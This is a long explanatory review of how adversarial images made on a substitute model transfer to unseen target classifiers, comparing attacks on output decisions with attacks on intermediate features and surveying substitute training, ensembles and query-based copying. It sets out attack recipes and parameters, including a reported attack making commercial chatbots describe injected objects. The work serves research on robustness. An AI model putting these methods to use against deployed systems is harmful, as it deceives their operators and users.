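# Transfer of Adversarial Examples to Unknown Models: Attacks on Output Decisions and Attacks on Intermediate Features

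## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer to an unknown model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, VGG-19, a widely used classifier, may correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label it a bus after a small change to the pixels, which people often cannot see (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*).

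Finding such a change is easiest for someone who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but owners of deployed models seldom release them. However, an adversarial example made on one model often makes a second model err too, even when the second has a different architecture and was trained on different data. This effect is called transfer. The attacker makes the image using a substitute model whose weights they have (also called a "surrogate" or "source" model), then gives it to a target model (or "victim") whose internals they have never seen. The attacker can try to change the substitute's final answer or distort the features it computes before that answer, and researchers disagree about which approach transfers better.

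### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format each number runs from 0 to 255. A classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers, and each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before:

x → h₁ → h₂ → … → hₙ → z → p → label

Here x is the image and the arrays h₁ to hₙ are the feature maps. Their shapes vary a good deal along the chain. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) lists the layer sizes of CaffeNet, an early classifier. CaffeNet's input is 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. The second convolutional layer produces 256 grids of 27 × 27, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Later grids are only 6 × 6, and a late layer called FC7 produces a plain list of 4,096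 numbers.

The last layer turns that list into logits z, one score per class. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the results on transfer, there are 1,000 of them. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the label is the class with the highest probability. A decision boundary is the set of images at which the two leading classes tie. Crossing it changes the label.

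### Loss, gradient and budget

Training a classifier requires a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The standard choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true class y. The loss is about 0.1 when p_y is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

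To craft an adversarial example, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries but requires the network's weights, so an attacker without access to the target needs a substitute model.

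Without a limit the task would be trivial, since one could simply paste in a picture of a bus. So the attacker solves a constrained problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute change to any single number, and ε is the perturbation budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, follows common practice and sets ε = 16/255. On the 0 to 255 scale, this lets every value in the image change at once by up to 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 5 anywhere from 0 to 21.

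The budget is a rough proxy for visibility. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks under one such limit and found that nearly all of them left more visible traces than the plain iterative baseline on five measures. Attacks with equal budgets can therefore differ in visibility, and one may succeed more often partly because it changes the image more visibly.

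The simplest way to spend the budget comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a small change η the loss moves by roughly the sum of ηᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

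The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. With 150,000 terms in the sum, tiny changes can add up to a large effect. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. The iterative version takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the result to the allowed range after each one. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, and 300 steps for targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong answer, the target class.

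### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines this setting broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Such knowledge is unrealistic for most deployed models, but NIST justifies studying the setting as a worst-case test.

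An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the outputs include logits or probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient numerically from many queries. If they include only the label, the attacker can still use a decision-based attack, a category that Brendel and colleagues set out to establish. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original by random steps, keeping a step only if the target still mislabels the result.

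A transfer attack, in its pure form, uses no access at all. The attacker makes the image on the substitute and submits it. Zhao and colleagues point out the practical advantage, which is that there is no stream of suspicious queries for the target's owner to notice. NIST's term "black-box" covers both this case and query access, so the word alone does not settle which one a paper means. (Grey-box is NIST's name for the range in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.)

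An attacker without access to the target model may still know something about it. Brendel and colleagues observe that transfer attacks need information about the training data to build a suitable substitute, and in the standard benchmarks the substitute and the target have usually both learned the same ImageNet classes. Some attackers also query the target for labels to train their substitute on, which makes the attack a hybrid of a transfer attack and a query attack.

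### Where the objective is read off

A gradient attack needs some quantity to push up or down, and the attacker can read that quantity off the substitute at different points in the chain. A decision-layer attack reads it at the end, from the logits or probabilities. A feature-layer attack reads it from the feature maps at one or more intermediate layers. Zhao and colleagues write the two gradients in matching form:

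decision layer: g = ∇ₓ L(f(x′), y)

feature layer: g = ∇ₓ d(fₗ(x′), fₗ(x))

Here fₗ(x) is the output of layer l, and d measures the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original. The first attack makes the true class less probable. The second changes the features that the later layers receive, which is expected to change the predicted label, although the formula contains no label.

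Both attacks take the gradient with respect to the input x and change only x. The feature-layer attacker does not overwrite the network's hidden values, and could not do so on the target. The attacks differ in where the backward pass starts. A decision-layer attack starts at the logits and backpropagates through every layer to the pixels, whereas a feature-layer attack starts at layer l, so the layers above l have no influence on the perturbation. The final test for both is the label that the target gives the finished image.

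"Decision-layer" attacks are easy to confuse with "decision-based" attacks. A decision-based attack, such as the Boundary Attack, queries the target model repeatedly and uses no gradients. A decision-layer attack computes gradients on the substitute model and, when used for transfer, sends nothing to the target until the adversarial image is finished.

### Counting success

The usual score is the transfer success rate. For a set A of adversarial examples made on the substitute, Wang and colleagues define it on a target f as

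success rate = (number of x′ in A with f(x′) ≠ y) / |A|.

For a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the target class. Adversarial examples commonly transfer, but those made with a basic attack often fail to. In their benchmark, the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, succeeded against ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time.

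Other papers use different denominators for the transfer rate. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) count only the examples that fool the substitute and calculate the share that also fool the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead starts with 500 images that every substitute and target system gets right before the attack.

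The choice of formula affects the measured transfer rate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images. Before the attack, the substitute labels all of them correctly and the target mislabels 100. After the attack, the substitute mislabels 800 and the target mislabels 400. Of those 400, 340 also fool the substitute, and 90 are images the target mislabelled before the attack. The first formula gives 400/1,000, or 40%. Gu and colleagues' version gives 340/800, or 42.5%. Counting only the images that both models originally labelled correctly gives 310/900, or about 34%.

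The first formula can be particularly misleading for targets that make many errors on ordinary images. A target that mislabels a fifth of unaltered photographs would show a 20% "success rate" without any attack. This may have affected the results of Wang and colleagues for an adversarially trained model, meaning one whose training included adversarial examples. The basic iterative attack scores 39.7% against this model, and GRA, a much stronger attack, scores only 49.7%. The same two attacks score 36.5% and 84.6% on VGG-16. Because the adversarially trained model's rate changes so little with the strength of the attack, much of the 39.7% probably comes from images the model gets wrong even without an attack.

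### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were the first to report transfer between neural networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong label and, with full access to a network, searched for a small perturbation that minimised the loss for that label plus a penalty on the perturbation's size. They then gave the resulting images to other networks, including some with different architectures or trained on separate portions of the data, and these networks often misclassified them too. This was unexpected, because if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training, a network trained differently should not have shared them. The use of a substitute model was not entirely new. Brendel and colleagues cite an attack by Biggio and colleagues from the same year, in which the substitute learned from labels that the attackers had observed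 on the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues added the one-step method a year later, which made adversarial examples quick to produce. They also measured whether models make the same mistakes. They made examples on a deep network for handwritten digits and tested them on a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models erred, the simpler one chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a third model, of a deliberately non-linear type, the corresponding figure was 54.3%. They attributed the agreement to nearly linear behaviour that the models share. Their perturbation budget for digits was 0.25, or about 64/255. That is defensible for images that are almost purely black and white, but it makes the figures a poor guide to photographs at 16/255.

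Both papers worked on the output. Sabour and colleagues were the first to aim at the deep features instead, again with full access to the network. Their method takes a source image x, a guide image x_g from a different class and a layer k, and solves

minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ,

where φₖ is the output of layer k and δ is usually 10/255. The result looks to a person like the source, but its features resemble those of the guide. On CaffeNet's FC7 layer, the distance to the guide's features fell on average to 12% of its starting value. At the second convolutional layer it fell only to 66%, so the same budget buys much less movement near the input.

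Although this objective doesn't include labels, the attack almost always changed them. Out of 100 random pairs attacked at FC7, no image kept the source's label and 95 took the guide's. Sabour and colleagues called these images feature adversaries, to distinguish them from the label adversaries of earlier work. They found that the features of a feature adversary lie among those of natural images of the guide's class, while those of a label adversary tend to lie apart from their nearest neighbours.

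Two of their control experiments help explain feature adversaries. When they replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images closed no more than a fifth of the distance to the guide, so linearity does not readily explain the effect. An untrained version of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights was about as easy to manipulate at FC7 as the trained one, which suggests that the architecture is at least part of the cause.

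Transfer was a side issue in the paper. On average, 54% of the feature adversaries made on one network also fooled the others, though the others usually didn't give the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues gave no matching figure for label adversaries on the same pairs, so we can't tell from the 54% whether targeting features helped transfer.

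## Why does a perturbation made on one model fool another?

A perturbation made on the substitute can fool the target only if both models react similarly to some of the same input changes. They need to agree only a little, as an example with two linear classifiers shows.

### An example with two linear classifiers

Suppose two classifiers each take three pixel values, compute a weighted sum of them as a score, and output "cat" when the score is positive. The substitute has weights (2, −1, 1) and the target has weights (1, −2, −0.5). The gradient of a linear score is simply its list of weights. To lower the substitute's score within a budget of 0.1, the attacker moves each value by 0.1 against the sign of its weight:

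| Pixel value | Step | Change in substitute's score | Change in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Total | | −0.4 | −0.25 |

The first two changes lower both models' scores because the corresponding weights have the same sign in both. The third change raises the target's score because it lowers a value whose weight in the target is negative. An attacker who knew the target's weights would reverse the third change and lower the score by 0.35. The transferred perturbation achieves 71% of that reduction, which is enough to change the label of an image the target scores at 0.2, but not of one it scores at 0.3.

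Much weaker agreement between the two models is enough when the input has many pixels. Suppose the target has 150,000 weights, each of size 0.01, and the attack can change each pixel by up to 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white-box attack lowers the target's score by 0.063 × 0.01 × 150,000, or about 94. An attack built on a substitute whose weights match the target's in sign on only 55% of the pixels still lowers the score by a tenth of that, or 9.4, because the other 45% cancel most of the effect. If the signs matched only by chance, the score would typically change by about 0.24 in either direction.

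Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer roughly as the result of perturbations lining up with the weight vectors of both models. However, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites a later finding that this explanation fails for models trained on ImageNet. Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients change from image to image, so one has to measure how closely the gradients of two networks agree.

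### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what to measure. They limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, instead of the largest change to any pixel, and treat the target's loss as linear near the image. The best perturbation on the substitute then points along the substitute's gradient, and it raises the target's loss by

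Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The size of ∇ℓ depends on the target alone, and a target with large gradients is easy to fool from any reasonably aligned substitute. The cosine gives the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer. For the two classifiers above it is 0.62.

A third quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss, meaning how much the loss at the adversarial example changes when the substitute is retrained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If it changes a lot, the attacker has probably found a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained model.

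To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues attacked classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained substitutes and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, and built a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying how strongly training penalised large weights. Complex targets were easier to fool because their gradients were larger, but perturbations made on complex substitutes transferred less well because those substitutes' loss was more variable. Attacks also came closer to white-box success when the gradients of the substitute and target were better aligned. A substitute trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it. The main findings also held for Android malware detection. However, both tasks had only two classes and the neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the advantage of simple substitutes may not carry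 over to ImageNet classifiers.

On the digits, small perturbations made on other models often fooled random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no useful gradient to align with. One tree, for example, output "8" whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attacker could change only a few features.

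*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a more general bound on the target's risk, the sum of the risk on the substitutes and a "transferability gap". Neither result explains why separately trained models should have similar gradients.

### Nearby decision boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured agreement by distance instead in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They moved in a straight line from a test image of a digit until one model's label changed, marking its decision boundary, and then found the second model's boundary along the same line. They tried lines towards the nearest image of another class, an adversarial example and a random input. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary.

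For two deep networks, the average distance to the substitute's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. The attack used perturbations of length 5, which go well past both boundaries. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. But a length of 5 is large. Spread over 784 pixels, it is a typical change of about 46/255 per pixel, nearly three times the usual limit for photographs. Attacks that barely cross the substitute's boundary have less margin for crossing the target's.

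Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions lead to an adversarial example. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the effect of the steepest one, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can work. That is 4 directions at α = 0.5 and 44 at α = 0.15. On fully connected digit networks, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The two models' regions of adversarial examples therefore overlap, so the attacker doesn't have to find one precise perturbation. For convolutional networks, which are closer to modern image classifiers, the average was only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled the target. The paper's main estimate of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to one pair of rather simple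 networks.

Part of the overlap comes directly from the data. In a test on images of 3s and 7s, Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image a distance of 4 towards the average image of the other class, without using a substitute model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

Two accurate but fragile models don't always share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed. They first trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixels, on the same images of 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of these pixels now perfectly distinguished 3s from 7s, but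 only the quadratic model could use it. Ordinary perturbations still easily fooled the linear model, and sign changes at the centre easily fooled the quadratic model. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, because the two no longer relied on the same evidence.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task has a single attack that fools every defender with at most roughly the square root of the attacker's computation, a defence that withstands every attacker with at most roughly the square root of the defender's, or both. If a task has no such defence, a single attack works on all those defenders, and the proof doesn't assume that their models resemble one another. The attacker can submit any inputs that the defender cannot tell from natural ones, so the theorem isn't about small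 changes to pixels, and it doesn't settle which case holds for recognising photographs.

### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers one account of the evidence that ordinary classifiers share. It proposes that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A "feature" here is any function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not a particular layer computes it. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image.

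Standard training optimizes for accuracy without regard to robustness, so a classifier will use both robust and fragile patterns. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both.

The main evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a new label for each training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier output the new label, then stored it under that label. The resulting dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested the network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

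On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3% when the new labels were random. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed rule; for example, every dog was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label real dogs as cats. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to identify real cats.

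To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on such a dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the theory, but with only five architectures, some other similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

One objection is that some visible information can leak into the perturbations and help the new network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by Gabriel Goh. Leakage could explain a small part of the 63.3%, but hardly the 43.7%, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are truly useful, arguing that if they were, it should be possible to learn good representations from them alone. The drop from 95.3% to 63.3% suggests that they are a poor replacement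 for the whole image.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer. A network trained on them fails to learn the original task, so they cannot be using predictive patterns in the data. This undermines the idea that all adversarial examples come from such patterns, but supports it for those that transfer.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successful perturbations fail to transfer. The study attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked how far each successful perturbation moved the average output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. It calls a perturbation that barely moves the copies' output an "adversarial bug". By its loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful examples were bugs at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. So at the budgets common in transfer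 research, most successful perturbations probably exploit something the networks share. The copies had the same architecture as the attacked network, however, so this test doesn't show what a convolutional network shares with a transformer. In a separate test, examples built not to transfer were also more fragile. Image changes commonly used in training, such as flips and small rotations, restored the original label for about 86% of them, against 4.5% of normal adversarial examples.

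Perturbations may transfer even to a target that does not learn its own features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, made perturbations on VGG16 and tested them on classifiers that use a hand-designed summary of edge directions. The perturbations lowered these classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% relative to its original level. The classifiers were weak, with 23% to 41% accuracy in cross-validation, and some of the drop may reflect sensitivity to any disturbance of edges. Still, the result suggests that depending on the same parts of the image can be enough for transfer, even if the target processes them quite differently.

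### Overlapping features inside the network

A newer explanation, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. For example, seven evenly spaced arrows in a plane are 51° apart, and activating one adds 62% of its strength to the reading for each neighbour. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small. An attacker can nudge many features together so that their small overlaps add up, much as the pixels did in the linear example.

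Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a toy network where they could see every direction. The input held evidence for seven classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. The network had to squeeze this through a hidden layer of just two numbers. They trained it repeatedly from different random starting weights, on three kinds of data:

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of the seven directions | Transfer success rate |
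|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | Differs from network to network | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Classes active alongside their neighbours in a ring | Nearly the same, up to rotation | 98% |

All the networks solved the task with over 95% accuracy, so accuracy alone does not produce transfer. The experiment changed the training data along with the geometry, so it did not isolate the effect of geometry. But for this linear setting, there is a proof that if two models' feature directions differ only by a rotation, the same input perturbations are optimal against both. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

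The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the logits, and used the overlaps between the classes' weight vectors to predict how an attack would change each class's logit. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that also compresses the representation. Networks with different starting weights developed similar overlaps. The mechanism therefore seems to matter in image classifiers when the representation is compressed, but the 98%, 33% and 5% figures all come from the toy network. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial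 vulnerability, but don't claim that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that more superposition made networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition. They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues, suggesting that the perturbation contains a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from this mixture.

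The two explanations differ on where the fragility comes from. If it comes from the photographs, a network with ample room for every feature should still learn fragile patterns, because they help it predict labels. Such a network should be much harder to fool if the fragility comes from packing features too tightly. Gorton and Lewis could not run this test because they had no way to control superposition in a real classifier. The two explanations are compatible on transfer, since both imply that models trained on similar data should end up with similar weaknesses.

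### What this implies for attacking outputs or features

None of these experiments directly compared decision-layer and feature-layer attacks, so what follows is inference. The most direct case for attacking the output is that the two models' boundaries are close together. If the target's boundary lies just beyond the substitute's, the attacker should push the image well past the substitute's boundary so that it also crosses the target's. Distorting features would help only to the extent that it moves the image in the same direction.

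Under the gradient formula, the effect of a small perturbation depends on how well it aligns with the target's loss gradient, whether the attack was on output decisions or intermediate features. A feature-layer attack should therefore transfer better if its gradients vary less between trained models than those of the classification loss. Demontis and colleagues measured only the classification-loss gradients.

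Under the fragile-patterns account, attacks on outputs and attacks on features can both transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They made the relabelled images by attacking the output, and made a second dataset by matching an image's features in the next-to-last layer to those of another image, much as Sabour and colleagues had done. New networks trained on either dataset learned to classify real photographs, so both objectives can reach patterns that other models use. Attacking features would have an advantage if intermediate layers hold more of what models share, and the final layers more of what is peculiar to each.

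If superposition explains transfer, whether it is better to attack the output or the hidden features depends on whether the models share output weights as well as hidden features. In the toy network, the best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps the input to the hidden layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the two classes' output weights. A change in the hidden features that is perpendicular to wₖ − wⱼ may distort them a great deal without raising class k's score relative to class j's. An attack that only maximises distortion can waste its perturbation budget on such changes. But if the target has similar hidden features and different output weights, wₖ − wⱼ is specific to the substitute, and an attack on the output may waste more of the budget.

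*Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes strong transfer between close relatives, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, to their similar feature extractors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared backbone, the main body of the network, mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Because two models can share some of these properties without sharing the others, one attack can transfer well between them while another transfers poorly.

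## How does an attacker get a useful substitute without knowing the target?

An attacker who has never seen the target cannot check how well a substitute's gradients align with the target's. If the target answers queries, the attacker can train a substitute to imitate its labels. Otherwise, they can download one or more public models that do a similar task. They can also retrain or modify a substitute so that its perturbations transfer better, though this sometimes makes the substitute a worse classifier.

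### Training a copy on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built substitutes without the target's weights or its training data. Their method is a loop:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit, and choose a standard architecture for the task.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
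3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each image x, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ is 0.1.
5. Add the new images to the old ones and return to step 2.

Step 4 moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for the new images help locate its decision boundary. Substitutes failed to learn when the new images came from random noise. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

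The best-known results come from attacks on commercial services of the time that trained a classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits, so they were attacking classifiers made for their own accounts. MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate. A substitute trained from an initial set of 150 digits was only 81.20% accurate, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. A second substitute, trained from an initial set of 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. With 800 queries and a logistic-regression substitute, the researchers produced adversarial examples that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

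These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, nearly five times the usual limit for photographs. Amazon's classifier was a form of logistic regression, so the substitute could match it easily. Harder tasks need more queries. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, the researchers started with up to 1,000 images, and doubling that set six times would produce up to 64,000. Expanding only a random sample in the later rounds cut the number of queries in one digit-recognition experiment from 102,400 to 3,600.

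### Choosing a public model

Most research on ImageNet avoids querying the target and uses public pretrained classifiers as substitutes, so the attacker has to guess which one resembles the target. *Defense That Attacks* shows how much this guess affects transfer. It generates untargeted adversarial examples on four small networks and tests them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It reports how often the target still gives the correct label, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

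Adversarial examples made with an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of DenseNet201, a larger model in the same family, from 74.80% to 8.45%. They lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, only from 83.80% to 53.05%. Examples made with a tiny transformer lowered ViT-B/16 to 33.90% and DenseNet201 to 34.25%. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, was the best ordinary substitute overall. Its examples reduced the average accuracy of the eight ordinarily trained targets to 22.8%, compared with 40.2% for the tiny transformer.

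### Attacking several substitutes at once

An attacker who cannot tell which model is closest can attack several together. Yanpei Liu and three co-authors proposed such an ensemble attack in 2016. In its simplest targeted form, the attacker solves

minimise (1/T) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x′), t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f₁ to f_T are the substitutes and t is the target class.

Averaging helps because it shrinks the parts of the gradients that are specific to each model. Suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and all these parts are mutually perpendicular. The cosine between one substitute's gradient and the target's is then only 0.10. Averaging T substitutes preserves the shared part and shrinks the private part to 3/√T, so the cosine rises to 0.25 with 16 models and 0.30 with 64. It can never exceed 0.32, because the attacker still doesn't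 know the target's private part.

Real ensembles also show diminishing returns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 public classifiers and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They made targeted examples from 100 images at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven other classifiers. The success rate roughly followed

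success rate = α log T + C,

where α depends mainly on the target's architecture and C also depends on the target class and other settings. Going from 32 models to 64 therefore adds about as much as going from one to two. The formula must fail eventually, since success cannot exceed 100%, and small ensembles varied a lot depending on which models they happened to contain. Liu and colleagues also prove a convergence result for independently drawn models, but they acknowledge that public ImageNet classifiers are not independent and that the proof does not directly explain the trend.

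Success followed this logarithmic trend only with algorithms that reduce the disagreement between the models' gradients. With plain averaging, success still improved as the ensemble grew towards 30 models, but the gradients increasingly cancelled one another and their average shrank towards zero.

The substitutes need not be classifiers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used 12 public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and pushed each image's CLIP features towards those of a picture of the target class. They asked commercial chatbots of 2024 to describe the altered images. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the intended object in 99% of cases when it was a cat and 52% when it was a car. At 8/255, the figures were 58% and 22%. All the chatbots tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

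Attacking a large ensemble takes a lot of compute because every step needs a backward pass through each model. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces the compute by using only some of the models at each step. With four substitutes, using two at a time took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4, and the average success rate over eight targets was 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four. An attacker who can query the target can also use its responses to adjust the weight of each substitute. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) does this with 20 models, and its targeted attacks needed three queries on average, far fewer than training a copy of the target would need.

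### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A more accurate substitute agrees with a good target more often, but its adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer better. Accuracy depends only on the labels a model gives to ordinary images, while the attack depends on how the model's output changes as those images are altered. Papernot and colleagues found early on that examples from a traffic-sign substitute with only 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42%.

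Zhao and colleagues provide a more striking case. They started with a ResNet-50 and compared five ways of refining it, using DenseNet121 as the target. They measured accuracy on images that the original model always got right, which is why it starts at 100%:

| Substitute | Transfer success rate | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 100.0% |
| SGM: favours gradients through the network's skip connections | 90.3% | 100.0% |
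| DSM: trained on soft labels | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| LinBP: smooths the activation function | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| RFA: adversarially trained | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| IAA: tunes skip connections and activations for transfer | 99.5% | 34.9% |

The substitute that transferred best misclassified almost two thirds of the ordinary images. Its outputs were also the least similar to the target's, with a divergence of 22.4, compared with 14.8 for the original. Tuning the network for transfer evidently made its gradients more useful even though it made its predictions worse.

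The table shows that an attacker can give up a great deal of accuracy without losing transfer. Zhao and colleagues also see a clear negative correlation between the two, which is a strong reading of six rows. Three substitutes with the same 100% accuracy range from 79.6% to 98.1% in transfer, and the low accuracy comes entirely from IAA, so the table doesn't show that losing accuracy helps.

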